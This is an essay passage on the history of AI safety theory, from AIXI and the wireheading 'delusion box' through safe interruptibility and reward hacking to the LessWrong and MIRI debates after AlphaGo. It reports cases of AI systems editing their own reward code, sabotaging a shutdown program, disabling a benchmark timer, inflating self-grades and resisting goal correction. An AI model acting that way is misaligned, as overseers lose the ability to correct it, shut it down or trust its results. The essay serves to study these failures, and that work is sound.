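Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, turned the same ideas into a scale. They defined intelligence informally as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and then wrote the intelligence of an agent $\pi$ as

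$$\Upsilon(\pi)=\sum_{\mu\in E}2^{-K(\mu)}\,V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

Here $E$ is the set of all computable environments whose total reward can't exceed 1, and $V^{\pi}_{\mu}$ is the agent's expected total reward in environment $\mu$. $K(\mu)$ is the length of the shortest program that describes the environment. Success in an environment that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of 1/1,024, compared with about one in a million for an environment that takes 20 bits.

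IBM's chess computer Deep Blue has a very low score on this scale because it does well in only one fairly complicated environment. A crude agent that keeps a table of which action brought the most reward after each observation would score higher. AIXI has the highest possible score. Legg and Hutter were less sure about people, because human brains are specialised for human senses and some learning algorithms might do better.

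The weights are the most disputable part. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects the appeal to Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the data. Another difficulty is technical, because a program's length depends on the computer that runs it. In 2015 Hutter and his doctoral student Jan Leike showed how serious this can be by choosing a universal computer on which the shortest programs describe worlds where any departure from a fixed routine brings zero reward forever. AIXI then sticks to that routine as long as it yields even a modest reward. The scale is therefore more useful for defining a goal than for ranking real systems.

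The formula also counts all reward the agent receives, regardless of its source. If an environment lets the agent fake its own reward, doing so raises the agent's score.

### Why deep reinforcement learning looked familiar

AIXI has no reasoning module, no concepts and no division between perception and memory. It does not use logic directly, but Hutter hoped to show that it would learn to reason logically if that helped it earn reward. A robot controlled by AIXI would have to learn vision, language and movement from scratch. In Goertzel's or Wang's view, this design leaves out most of what an AGI designer has to supply, and DQN left out the same things.

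Goertzel and Hutter drew opposite conclusions from the fact that AIXI would need an impossible amount of computing power. In notes for the AGI list, Jan records Goertzel's view that AIXI shows AGI to be a problem of limited resources, since the program would be trivial with unlimited space and time. Goertzel took this as a reason to work on architecture, which he saw as the way a real mind copes with its limits. According to the same notes, Hutter planned to define the problem without any limits first and then approximate the solution.

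The best approximation of AIXI by 2012 was a program that combined a data compressor with a tree search method that had recently done well in computer Go. It learned Pac-Man, tic-tac-toe and a small version of poker by trial and error, without being given the rules. In February 2012 Hutter wrote that it would be "sensational" if a single algorithm could learn all of the hundreds of other arcade games from the 1980s this way, and he thought a variant of this program could do it.

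DeepMind posted its first Atari paper 22 months later. Hutter had picked the right test, but he was wrong about the algorithm, since DQN does not model the game or search. Joel Veness, who had led the work on the AIXI approximation, also helped build the Arcade Learning Environment, the software through which DQN played the games that made deep reinforcement learning famous.

Hutter considered existing approaches to AI to be approximations of his theory, AIXI, which made DQN easy to accept. But calling DQN an approximation of AIXI explains very little, because almost any program that learns from reward can count as one. The AIXI formula gives no reason to use a convolutional network or experience replay.

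### The delusion box

The 2011 AGI conference proceedings open with two papers by Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring that won a prize for AGI theory that year. The second, *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, objects to AIXI's assumption that the agent sits outside the world and can't touch its own inputs. A real robot can reach its own cameras, so Ring and Orseau placed a *delusion box* between the world and the agent. At each step the agent sends an ordinary action to the world and a small program to the box, and the program can change what the world sends back before the agent sees it.

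Suppose a warehouse robot gets a reward of 0.6 for each step it spends sorting parcels. It could instead spend one step without reward setting up the delusion box, which then reports a reward of 1 on every later step. Over ten steps, sorting gives a total of 6 and the box gives 9. The box also gives more over three steps, 2 against 1.8, but over two steps sorting gives more, 1.2 against 1.

An agent that looks further ahead is therefore more likely to cheat. Legg and Hutter had used a playground slide to illustrate the value of planning. Sliding down earns far more than resting at the bottom, but climbing earns nothing, so an agent that considers only the next reward never climbs. The same foresight that solves this problem also leads an agent to the delusion box.

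The agent may not be certain that the box exists. Let $p$ be the probability it assigns to the box and $\bar r$ the average reward it expects from honest work if there is one. Trying the box is worth more than $p$ a step. Ignoring it is worth less than $p\bar r + (1-p)$, even if a world without a box would pay the full reward of 1. The agent therefore cheats no later than when

$$p > \frac{1}{2-\bar r}$$

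With $\bar r$ at 0.6, it needs to be about 71% sure.

Ring and Orseau compared four kinds of agent, and only one did not use the box. The reward-seeking agent uses it for the reason just given. A goal-seeking agent, whose goal is a certain pattern of observations, has the box display that pattern as soon as this is quicker than producing it without the box. In the warehouse, it would have the camera show an empty floor. An agent that tries to predict its inputs has the box repeat something predictable, such as a blank screen.

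The agent that resists tampering with its observations is the one that seeks knowledge. It tries to rule out as many as possible of the worlds it might be in, and observations it has written itself can't help with that. In *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents*, Orseau recommended this kind of agent partly because it needs no teacher to hand out rewards. Ring and Orseau concluded that it may be the best basis for an AGI.

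This is a strange recommendation for anyone who has to live with the agent. It would not lie to itself, but it would have no interest in sorting parcels or in the people around it, except as sources of information. Practical versions can also get distracted. In 2018, Yuri Burda and colleagues tested agents that earn reward for surprise. They put a television with random channels in a maze and let the agent change the channel. The agent became much slower at finding the exit.

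Ring and Orseau then let the environment read and change the agent's code. A reward-seeking agent with a delusion box no longer needs to do the task, because it already receives the maximum reward. Only a change to its program can lower that reward, so it behaves exactly like an agent whose sole purpose is to survive. It still observes the real environment because it alters only its reward, whereas the goal-seeker and the predictor must give up their real observations to succeed.

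They argued this for a simplified case in which the only possible change replaces the agent with a "simpleton" that always does the same thing. They called their results "statements" supported by "arguments" and did not claim to have proved them. The conclusion depends on the agent being very capable and having complete control over its own reward, but the reasoning is hard to fault under those conditions.

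Yudkowsky had already argued in an SL4 message, linked in Dixon-Luinenburg (2020), that AIXI would find ways to control its reward channel. Hutter was less worried. He guessed that AIXI probably wouldn't hack its reward system the way a person does by taking drugs, because an early death would make its long-term reward small, though he referred readers to Ring and Orseau. The warehouse robot would earn only 4 if it neglected its battery and stopped after five steps, but a robot that can still see its battery gauge has a strong reason to keep itself charged.

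Bill Hibbard, in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), proposed a different way to resist. The agent builds a model of the world from its observations, and its goal applies to the state of the world in that model. The warehouse robot would predict that the parcels would still be on the floor after it used the box, so it would see no value in using it. This approach requires an accurate model, but *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* points out that an agent with a bad model has simpler problems, since it may mistake a pistol for a hair dryer and shoot itself.

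Hibbard's approach handles accuracy well, but somebody still has to state the goal in terms of the model. It therefore faces de Blanc's problem of tying a goal to a machine's model of the world.

### Learning what to value

Daniel Dewey's "Learning What to Value", from the same conference, tried to avoid writing the goal down at all. Dewey's agent is uncertain which utility function $U$ it ought to maximize, and treats its experience as evidence. It rates an action $a$ by considering each history $h$ that might follow:

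$$\text{value}(a)=\sum_{h}P(h\mid a)\sum_{U}P(U\mid h)\,U(h)$$

*Value learners & wireheading* explains the method with a drone that must deliver a sandwich to a customer, either at home or at work. Suppose the drone thinks there is a 70% chance that the customer wants it at work. Flying there straight away is worth 0.7. Asking first is worth nearly 1, because the drone will then know where to go, whatever the answer. Such an agent has a reason to ask questions, which AIXI has only if asking leads to reward.

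However, the formula evaluates each future using the beliefs about $U$ that the agent would hold *in that future*, so the agent can gain by manipulating the evidence it receives. For example, the drone could persuade the customer to say "at work" because the office is closer.

Some people who knew practical reinforcement learning found this literature odd. When Tyler (2011) posted Dewey's abstract to a newsgroup, Curt Welch asked how anyone could write a paper about reinforcement learning machines and never mention the field. Welch was rude, but the theorists were indeed far removed from practical work. Ring and Orseau's paper, for example, cites six works, all theoretical.

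*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016) repaired, in theory, a flaw in agents that learn their goals from reward. In its example, a chess agent assigns a probability of 2/3 to the goal of avoiding a loss and 1/3 to the goal of losing. Losing is worth −1 under the first goal and +1 under the second, and a neutral position is worth 0 under both, so the agent should avoid losing. But it can lose on purpose and set its reward sensor to always read 1. The agent then takes a reward of 1 for a lost game as proof that losing was the goal, and counts the loss as a complete success.

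Their remedy compares two predictions. $B(r\mid s)$ is the probability that the agent will *receive* reward $r$ in state $s$, and $C(r\mid s)$ is the probability that $s$ *deserves* reward $r$, given the agent's present beliefs about the goal. The agent may take an action only if the two agree in every state that the action could lead to:

$$B(r\mid s)=C(r\mid s)$$

With the sensor rigged, the agent is certain to receive a reward of 1 for losing, but it believes there is only a 1/3 chance that losing deserves that reward. Because these probabilities differ, it rules the action out. It values losing with the sensor intact at 2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 1 = −1/3, so it avoids that too. The agent can still learn from the rewards it gets, but it can't choose an action whose effect on its beliefs is predictable in advance. In the paper's analogy, a person should learn that there is milk from seeing it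 in the fridge, not from deciding to look.

The method's main attraction is that nobody has to list the forbidden kinds of tampering. Everitt and Hutter tried it in a toy world with 20 states and 10 candidate goals. The ordinary agent always chose a state in which its sensor was stuck at the maximum, while the agent using their method could usually choose only among states with an accurate sensor.

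The theorem covers an agent that takes one action and receives one reward. It also assumes that $B$ and $C$ agree whenever the sensor is honest, and the paper leaves open how to ensure this in general. In the toy world, the agent could work out suitable beliefs about the goal from two situations in which the sensor was known to be honest. A language model has no such pair of tables for developers to compare, and nobody has found a good substitute.

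### Agents that can rewrite their own goals

Orseau and Ring's other 2011 paper poses the "Simpleton Gambit", in which a famous scientist whom you trust completely offers you an operation that will make you happy for ever but as intelligent as a stone. Whether an artificial agent would accept depends on how it values its future.

In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) distinguished three cases. In their example, a chess agent playing through a text interface discovers a bug that lets it replace its goal with one that rates every outcome at 1. Suppose it expects to win six of its next ten games if it keeps its goal, and none if it changes the goal, because it would stop trying.

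| Agent | How it rates future games | Keep the goal | Change the goal | Main risk |
|---|---|---:|---:|---|
| Hedonistic | By the goal it will have at the time | 6 | 10 | May care only about surviving |
| Ignorant | By its present goal, assuming it will play as it does now | 6 | 6 | May damage itself by accident |
| Realistic | By its present goal, using the moves it would really make | 6 | 0 | Resists correction |

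Only the realistic agent reliably keeps playing chess. Omohundro's claim that advanced systems would protect their goals therefore holds only if the agent foresees how a change would affect its behaviour and judges the result by its current goal.

Keeping a goal is desirable only if the goal is right. If the designers try to correct a mistake in it, the realistic agent has the same reason to stop them as it had to leave the bug alone. It may also switch off its own ability to learn new values. The theorem also does not rule out the agent tampering with the chessboard program to make itself appear to win.

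The paper grew out of a workshop in a series that MIRI supported, and Everitt and colleagues thanked Leike and Orseau for comments. They also cited the DQN and AlphaGo papers as examples of systems to which their conclusions might apply. This was far-fetched in 2016, because DQN could only choose joystick inputs and had no access to the software that produced its score.

### From the conferences to DeepMind

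Orseau was working at DeepMind by 2016. Leike joined that year, and Tom Everitt followed after finishing his doctoral thesis, *Towards Safe Artificial General Intelligence*, under Hutter. Legg, who had known the AGI community since working for Goertzel's Webmind, was already there as a founder. Hutter arrived in 2019.

In "Safely Interruptible Agents" (2016), Orseau and Stuart Armstrong of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute studied what an agent learns when people keep stopping it. Their example is a robot that can sort boxes indoors or do more valuable work outside, but when it rains somebody has to switch it off and carry it in. If outdoor work is worth 10, indoor work is worth 6, and rain interrupts half the outdoor trips, those trips seem to be worth only 5, so the robot learns to stay inside. The designers did not intend this, and a cleverer robot might learn to avoid the person with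 the switch.

Whether an agent learns to avoid interruptions depends on its learning rule. Q-learning, the method behind DQN, revises its estimate of an action by using the value of the best next action. The estimate for outdoor work therefore stays at 10 even if somebody forces the robot to do something else. A close relative called Sarsa uses the value of the action that actually came next, and does learn to avoid interruptions, though Orseau and Armstrong showed how to correct it. They also extended the result to ideal agents of the AIXI type, which makes their paper a clear example of conference theory meeting practical deep learning.

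The result only removes a bias that interruptions introduce into learning. A system may still avoid a shutdown for other reasons, such as to finish its task. In 2025 Palisade Research gave OpenAI's o3 a series of mathematics problems and warned it that the computer would shut down partway through. When o3 was not instructed to allow the shutdown, it sabotaged the shutdown program in 79 of 100 runs.

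"Concrete Problems in AI Safety", also from 2016, came mainly from Google Brain and OpenAI, and did more than any AIXI paper to make safety respectable among machine learning researchers. Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues described five problems that people could study in ordinary systems. One was *reward hacking*, in which a system earns a high score without doing what its designers wanted. In their example, a cleaning robot that earns reward for seeing no mess might disable its vision. This is the same problem as the delusion box, and the paper cites Ring and Orseau, Hibbard, and Everitt and Hutter among earlier theoretical work. But reward hacking is broader than tampering, because it also covers systems that leave the scoring alone, such as a boat in a racing game that circles forever to collect bonus points.

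The closest connection is "AI Safety Gridworlds" (2017), a set of eight small games from DeepMind. Five of its eight authors came from this circle. Legg, Leike and Everitt were Hutter's former students, Orseau had co-invented the delusion box, and Pedro Ortega had two short papers in the 2011 proceedings edited by Schmidhuber and colleagues. In the games that test for misbehaviour, the agent sees a reward, and a hidden score measures how well it does what the designers want.

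In one game the agent waters tomatoes and earns reward for each tomato that looks watered. If it steps on a certain square, a bucket covers its head and every tomato looks watered. The two deep reinforcement learning programs that DeepMind tested earned plenty of reward in this game but had poor hidden scores. In another game the agent can drink whisky for a small reward on its way to some gold, but afterwards it moves mostly at random. Q-learning assumes that its next action will always be the best one. This assumption makes it indifferent to interruptions, but also makes it overlook the effects of the whisky, as Everitt and colleagues' ignorant agent would.

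Later work kept the theory and made the settings more realistic. In 2017 Everitt, Victoria Krakovna, Orseau, Hutter and Legg analysed agents whose reward signal is sometimes wrong, and showed that such agents do better when they can learn about the reward for one state while in another. *REALab* (2020) cites that paper and the 2016 conference paper, and describes a simulated world in which feedback passes through physical blocks that the agent can push around.

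In 2025 Sebastian Farquhar, Rohin Shah and colleagues at DeepMind returned to the problem of foresight. They trained agents to consider only the reward for their next step, plus an overseer's opinion of whether that step looked sensible for the long run. Trained this way, the warehouse robot would lose 0.6 by setting up the delusion box and gain nothing from the later steps. In one test, an ordinary agent learned to block a security camera with a box to collect extra reward, but an agent trained by the new method did not. However, the new method prevents agents from discovering good long-term plans that the overseer doesn't recognize.

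Leike and Legg also worked with Paul Christiano and Amodei of OpenAI on a 2017 paper about learning a reward function from people's choices between pairs of short video clips. The method became the basis for training language models on human feedback, and Leike went on to lead alignment teams at OpenAI and Anthropic. The AGI community contributed people to this work more than theory, since the method draws more on earlier research on learning from preferences than on AIXI.

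### Reward seeking in trained models

Ring and Orseau's agent reasoned about its reward, and for years no trained system could do that. In 2024 Carson Denison and colleagues at Anthropic trained a language model on a series of tasks that were increasingly easy to cheat on, ending with one in which it could edit the code that calculated its own reward. It did so in 45 of 32,768 trials, although nobody had trained it to. In June 2025 METR, a group that tests leading models, reported that o3 cheated in about 30% of its attempts at a set of AI research tasks. In one task, which scored the speed of a program, o3 disabled the step that made the timer wait for the graphics processor to finish, so the measured time was much too short.

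Models can also tamper with their reward by grading their own work too highly. *Does self-evaluation enable wireheading in language models?* (2025) reports that models inflated their own grades when the grades determined their reward, but did not get more answers right. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026), a paper on wireheading in simpler learning agents, cites both that study and Everitt and Hutter's 2016 paper, so wireheading researchers still read the conference work.

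A model's behaviour alone doesn't show why it cheats or behaves well. As long as the grader rewards the right thing, a model that seeks its grader's approval will act the same as one that aims to do what its developers intend. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tries to distinguish the two by changing what models believe about their graders.

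They trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. For one copy, the documents claimed that the automatic grader preferred one style of code and the company's leadership preferred the opposite. For the other copy, they swapped the two. If $R(G_f, D_{\neg f})$ is how often a copy shows feature $f$ when it believes that the grader favours $f$ and the developers oppose it, then the measure of reward seeking is

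$$R(G_f,D_{\neg f})-R(G_{\neg f},D_f)$$

One test measured how often a model broke an explicit promise of honesty to finish a task. A late version of o3, from a training run without safety training, broke its promise 87% of the time when it believed that the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9% of the time when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty. An earlier version from the same run broke its promise 40% and 24% of the time, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points during the run.

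The comparison has to use cases where the grader and someone else disagree, because models tend to assume that everyone agrees. In a preliminary experiment, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law required a certain style of code. It concluded that the leadership must support the law, and adopted the style.

Højmark and colleagues used documents instead of telling the model what the grader wanted because capable models recognize such instructions as a test. One model reasoned that it should side with users because the graders would reward that, so its apparent preference for users was reward seeking. To check the method, they applied it to models they had trained to please the grader, users or the leadership. In short programming tasks, it correctly identified whom each model had been trained to please. Training OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b to cheat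 raised its average shift toward the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points.

The results are good evidence that this kind of training can make a model care about its grader. They don't show that the public version of o3 behaves like this, because OpenAI gave that version safety training. The documents also made honesty more prominent in general. In the early version, both sets of documents reduced promise-breaking below its original level, so the early figures are harder to interpret than the late ones.

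These models also differed from AIXI in that they received no reward during the tests. AIXI would tamper because it expected reward to follow, whereas o3 acted on what it believed a grader would want, even with nothing to gain. Ring and Orseau's theory therefore predicted the conflict between the signal and the task better than it predicted the motive. Højmark and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can't distinguish a model that values approval for its own sake from one that seeks approval to protect some other aim. Only the first resembles the agent with the delusion box, and there is little evidence so far that any model has become a pure survival machine.

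Alex Turner made the main objection to this whole line of argument in a 2022 essay, "Reward is not the optimization target". AIXI maximizes reward by definition. In a trained network, reward changes the weights, strengthening whatever computations came before it, and the network need not represent reward or pursue it. A robot that earns reward for sorting parcels may come to pursue sorted parcels, or just the movements involved, and if it never tries the delusion box during training, training won't strengthen a habit of using it. In a well-known experiment, researchers rewarded an agent for reaching a coin at the right-hand end of each level. When they moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the right-hand end.

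This objection is sound against anyone who claims that reinforcement learning *must* produce an agent like AIXI. Højmark and colleagues accept that a model can earn high reward without having any concept of reward. They count a model as reward-seeking only to the extent that its beliefs about the grader change what it does, which makes the disagreement testable by experiment. They also explain why training might favour a reward-seeking model. Pleasing the grader works in every training environment, while a liking for parcels works only in warehouses, so attending to the grader becomes more advantageous as training becomes more varied. Turner's robot has to find the delusion box by chance, but a language model has already been trained on text about graders, tests and cheating before its reinforcement learning starts.

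The most direct evidence comes from inside the networks. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Fable 5 internally distinguishes training environments that are easy to cheat in from those that are not. This distinction grew during training, as did reasoning about graders that the model did not write down. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the model's representation of the grader, its behaviour changed and it earned less reward, so in that model, at least, the representation had come to influence behaviour.

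## LessWrong and MIRI after AlphaGo

The AIXI theorists could continue their work at DeepMind, because a reward-seeking agent raises much the same problems whether it is defined by a formula or built with a neural network. MIRI had more to lose from deep learning, because it had spent years preparing for an AI whose reasoning people could follow and prove things about. By early 2016, some of its readers were asking whether that had been a mistake.

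### From SL4 to MIRI

In the late 1990s Yudkowsky posted on the Extropians' mailing list. An early member recalls in *My Recollection of How This All Got Started* that Yudkowsky complained there about how few people could think coherently about technology too many "shock levels" beyond what they already knew. He started a separate list, SL4, named after shock level four, the most extreme. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of the rationality community* dates the list's first email to 6 February 2000, five months before the Singularity Institute was founded.

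Members of the SL4 mailing list argued about whether AGI would be dangerous by default. Yudkowsky said it would, and convinced some of them. He also came to think that most of his correspondents reasoned too badly to help. One member recalls that Yudkowsky was so frustrated after one exchange that he wrote a guide to Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in light of new evidence. According to LessWrong's wiki, he then went largely quiet on the list to do safety research himself, made less progress than he wanted, and decided to teach the reasoning skills he thought the research required.

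Yudkowsky published his essays on Overcoming Bias, a blog that Robin Hanson started in 2006, where the two also debated takeoff. The essays became the starting material for LessWrong in February 2009, and some of the site's first users came from SL4, according to LessWrong's *History of Less Wrong*. After the 2012 Singularity Summit, the institute sold the Summit and took the name MIRI, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. LessWrong taught a theory of good reasoning based on probability, and MIRI wanted an AI whose designers could show that it reasoned well.

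### Yudkowsky's doubts about neural networks

Yudkowsky set out his view of neural networks in "Logical or Connectionist AI?", a November 2008 essay. "Connectionist" is an older word for AI based on neural networks. MinibearRex (2012), in *[SEQ RERUN] Logical or Connectionist AI?* passes on the one-line summary that logical and connectionist AI are only two designs out of many, though they look like opposite sides of a great struggle.

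Yudkowsky criticized the argument that neural networks would produce general intelligence because programs built on logic had failed to, and networks were supposedly the opposite of logic. He replied that no one can learn from ten thousand failures what will work. He added that networks had also been failing for 30 years, and that he was tired of hearing people sell them as a revolution.

Readers still disagree about whether he was attacking the networks or only their marketing. He called backpropagation, the standard way of training them, ridiculously simple and good at a wide range of problems. It works out how much each weight contributed to the error and moves every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. He even thought a network was easier to analyse than a logic program, because more of the thinking happened on the chip and less in the head of whoever typed in the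 facts. In a 2023 talk he said nearly the opposite, calling networks "giant, inscrutable matrices", but by then they had grown to many billions of weights. Despite his earlier praise, he added under the 2008 essay that he was "no fan of neurons", and he plainly didn't expect networks to lead to AGI soon.

It is hard to tell when Yudkowsky changed his mind about deep learning. One participant remembers a Facebook discussion, sometime between 2014 and 2017, in which he accepted deep learning as real evidence but still denied that it was the royal road to AGI. The participant couldn't find the text, so the recollection is weak evidence.

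MIRI's research at the time certainly had little to do with networks. The first paper covered in Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI’s Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) is by Benja Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar and concerns *reflection*, a formal system's ability to reason about itself. MIRI cared about this because an AI that builds a successor needs grounds for trusting it. Suppose the successor acts only on statements that it has proved. Writing $\Box P$ for "$P$ is provable", the first AI would like to accept $\Box P \to P$ for every statement $P$, meaning that whatever the successor proves is true. Löb's theorem stands in the way if both use the same logic:

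$$\text{if } \vdash \Box P \to P, \text{ then } \vdash P$$

A system that can prove "if $P$ is provable, then $P$ is true" can already prove $P$. If it could prove this for every statement, it could therefore prove every statement, including false ones. This is a deep problem for an AI that reasons by proof, but it didn't arise for DQN, which didn't use proofs.

### The universal learning machine

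In June 2015 Jacob Cannell argued on LessWrong that much of the site's picture of the mind was wrong. His post, *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine*, contrasts two theories. On the *evolved modularity* view, which had influenced Yudkowsky's essays, the mind is a collection of programs that evolved for particular jobs, such as recognising faces or spotting predators. Cannell thought instead that a brain starts with a learning rule, a reward system, some rough wiring and a few simple circuits, and learns almost everything else.

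His best evidence came from ferrets in which researchers had rerouted the nerves from the eyes to the part of the cortex that normally handles hearing. That area developed edge detectors, as the visual cortex does, and the ferrets could see with it, though less well than usual. Similarly, some blind people who navigate by clicking their tongues process the echoes in what is normally visual cortex.

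Cannell also argued that the human genome is too small to specify each connection in the brain. A worm's genes can do this for its tiny brain, but a person has about 100 trillion connections and a genome of roughly 6 billion bits, or one bit for every 17,000 connections. The genome therefore has to describe large regions by simple repeating patterns, and the detail has to be learned.

He took DQN as further support. To him, deep learning's successes, which now included Atari games, proved that simple designs combined with general learning were a path to AGI, and perhaps the only one. In the comments he called the Atari player the most successful early precursor of AGI. "Proved" was much too strong, because DQN couldn't score a point in Montezuma's Revenge.

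In a comment on *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine*, a critic listed evidence for built-in modules. The same brain regions do the same jobs in different people and even in different species. Damage to one region can leave a person permanently unable to recognise faces. Many newborn mammals are capable of complex behaviour within hours, too soon to have learned it. Cannell replied that every brain is under similar pressure to keep connections short, so learning tends to put each function in the same place. This is a reasonable explanation of the layout, but he conceded that circuits for things like walking are innate.

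Another participant argued that DQN lacked a memory, and predicted that such systems would be improved by adding structure and specialised components, with one kind of network for vision and another for language. Cannell challenged this person to name specific predictions for the next five years and expected to win any bet. He would have won a bet on the need for separate kinds of network, because in 2020 Google researchers cut photographs into patches and fed them to a transformer, a design from language processing, and with enough training data it matched the best convolutional networks. But the transformer's design draws very little on the brain, so its success supports Cannell's view of learning much more than his account of the cortex.

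Others on the site expected the excitement to pass. One predicted that deep learning would do exactly as well at achieving AGI as every previous "latest thing", and that in ten years it would be one more chapter in Russell and Norvig's textbook. This commenter claimed no expertise and relied only on the track record of earlier trends. People who disagreed pointed out that deep networks could use far more computing power than older methods, and that one had predicted experts' Go moves with 54% accuracy. A sceptic found that number hard to interpret. It turned out to be a good clue, since AlphaGo's policy network did the same task with 57% accuracy.

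The textbook's fourth edition, published in 2020, included a chapter on deep learning and another on its use in language. The forecast was literally correct, but deep networks later replaced much of what the other chapters covered.

### AlphaGo and the chess objection

DeepMind announced its win over Fan Hui on 27 January 2016. Yudkowsky wrote on Facebook the same day that the win was a sign that little time remained, unlike Deep Blue's victory at chess or self-driving cars. He also wrote that people without expertise are too easily alarmed by AI news.

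He concluded that "Human neural intelligence is not that complicated" and that current algorithms were beginning to touch its foundations. He did not conclude that deep learning would itself produce AGI. Chess methods fail at Go, which people play largely by intuition, using a cortex that evolved for other things. A network had now learned something like that intuition, and one network design had already learned dozens of Atari games, so perhaps these algorithms generalised in the way the cortex does. If intelligence came from a few simple principles on a large scale, rather than from hundreds of intricate mechanisms that researchers would have to discover one by one, there might not be much left to find.

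A member answered in the thread *[Link] AlphaGo* that people could have made the same argument when programs first beat strong players at draughts and chess. Chess players use the same cortex as Go players, and people at the time thought that searching through huge numbers of possibilities was the foundation of intelligence. Search turned out to be useful but did not lead to AGI.

Bayes' theorem shows what the two sides disagreed about:

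$$\frac{P(\text{simple}\mid\text{AlphaGo})}{P(\text{complicated}\mid\text{AlphaGo})}=\frac{P(\text{simple})}{P(\text{complicated})}\times\frac{P(\text{AlphaGo}\mid\text{simple})}{P(\text{AlphaGo}\mid\text{complicated})}$$

Suppose someone is initially 25% confident that intelligence is simple, and thinks AlphaGo had an 80% chance of appearing by 2016 if it is. If the chance was only 20% if intelligence is complicated, the person should now be 57% confident that it is simple. If that chance was instead 60%, because people always find some clever special method for games, confidence should rise only to 31%. The chess objection is that the true figure is closer to 60%.

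In his defence, Yudkowsky argued that AlphaGo's method mattered more than its result, because it had learned how to judge positions, whereas Deep Blue's programmers had written its rules for doing so. A supporter added that vision takes up about a tenth of the cortex and the rest uses the same circuitry, so programs that excel at both vision and Go suggest that other abilities are near. The critic replied that a laptop uses the same circuits for a spreadsheet and a video game. This is a good reply to the anatomical argument, although a cortex has to learn most of its programs and a laptop runs programs that people write.

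They also disagreed about data. The supporter estimated that a professional might have seen 100,000 games by the end of a ten-year career, or up to 20 million positions, not far short of AlphaGo's 29 million. Someone calculated that this meant 27 games a day and thought that was too many. The comparison also omits that AlphaGo trained on each position nearly 200 times and then played millions of games against itself.

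A third group took a middle position, that AI could now learn any well-specified task given enough training data. Sceptics replied that some tasks lacked enough data. Data about a changing economy goes out of date faster than it accumulates, and there was hardly any data for proving theorems. DeepMind later got round the shortage of theorem-proving data when it built AlphaProof. It had a language model translate about a million ordinary mathematics problems into formal ones for the system to practise on.

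The critics were right that AlphaGo's method didn't extend far, because its search needed exact rules and a clear winner. Yudkowsky was closer to the truth about what AlphaGo's success indicated. He had suggested that the next sign might be a sudden jump in machine programming, still below human level but reaching things people had considered impossibly hard for AI. In 2021 OpenAI's Codex solved 28.8% of a set of short programming problems on which GPT-3 had scored zero. OpenAI had made Codex by training a GPT model further on public code, without a new theory of how programmers think.

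### The match with Lee Sedol

In *Eliezer Yudkowsky on AlphaGo's Wins*, Yudkowsky (2016) used the match in Seoul to illustrate ideas that MIRI had developed for much more powerful systems. Professional commentators thought each of the early games was close until late in play. But AlphaGo maximises its probability of winning, and a half-point win counts as much as a twenty-point one. People build a visible lead because it usually helps them win, whereas AlphaGo did without one because its goal didn't require it. Yudkowsky thought any strong optimiser would tend to drop features that people take for granted but never put into the goal.

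Yudkowsky's other example was an air conditioner. Someone in the 11th century who saw a diagram of one would not recognise it as a way to cool a house, because the design depends on facts about pressure and heat that nobody then knew. Go professionals were in a similar position when they took some of AlphaGo's moves for mistakes. Yudkowsky advised assuming that the professionals were wrong. If a person thinks the best move is X and the machine plays Y, the person should conclude that Y is better.

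Then AlphaGo lost the fourth game with some plainly bad moves. Yudkowsky added a note to his piece saying that this had surprised him and partly invalidated what he had written. AlphaGo now looked "superhuman with bugs", a case he admitted MIRI hadn't thought through in much detail. This case arises when an AI has little or no ability to improve itself, and MIRI was only starting to consider such systems.

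Later games support both the original piece and the note. In 2017 AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, then the world's top-ranked player, by half a point in the first game of their match, as expected of a program indifferent to its margin. Yudkowsky also expected fully debugged Go programs within a few years, but in 2022 Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues found a serious bug in KataGo, a program far stronger than any person. They trained an opponent that lures KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then captures it. The opponent won over 97% of its games against KataGo, even though amateurs can beat that opponent. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, learned the trick and won 14 games out of 15.

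The advice to trust the machine's move works well in ordinary play but fails badly against an opponent who looks for blind spots. Trained networks seem to have such blind spots even when they are superhuman overall, unlike the flawless optimisers in MIRI's theory.

### Wei Dai and Paul Christiano on deference

During the match, a LessWrong member wrote that Yudkowsky had probably been wrong to bet against neural networks and asked whether MIRI should rethink its approach. One person compared MIRI to somebody who studies nuclear safety without studying nuclear physics. Another answered that doing AI research would have helped only if MIRI had done it well without taking too much time from safety.

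Wei Dai, a computer engineer whose 1998 proposal for digital money anticipated Bitcoin, thought MIRI could never have won a race to build AGI. It had little money and could use only designs that it could predictably make Friendly, while its competitors could use whatever worked. He knew of only one other fairly developed approach, by Paul Christiano, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, and he was sceptical of it.

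Christiano had described a scheme called ALBA early in 2016. It was meant to work with almost any kind of machine learning, and its core is a repeated step:

$$A_{n+1} = \text{Train}\big(\text{Amplify}(H, A_n)\big)$$

Here $H$ is a person and $A_n$ is the current AI assistant. *Amplify* means giving the person many copies of the assistant, to split up a question too hard for either alone. To judge a plan for a bridge, for example, the person might have one copy check the loads and another read the soil report. *Train* then produces a faster assistant that learns to act in ways the whole team would approve of, and the cycle repeats. In 2017 Christiano compared this cycle with AlphaGo Zero, a version of AlphaGo that learned without human games. Tree search improves the network's choice of move, and training then teaches the network to choose the better move directly. The analogy is close, except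 that the rules of Go determine who won, while ALBA relies on the team's judgement, whose errors could build up over many rounds.

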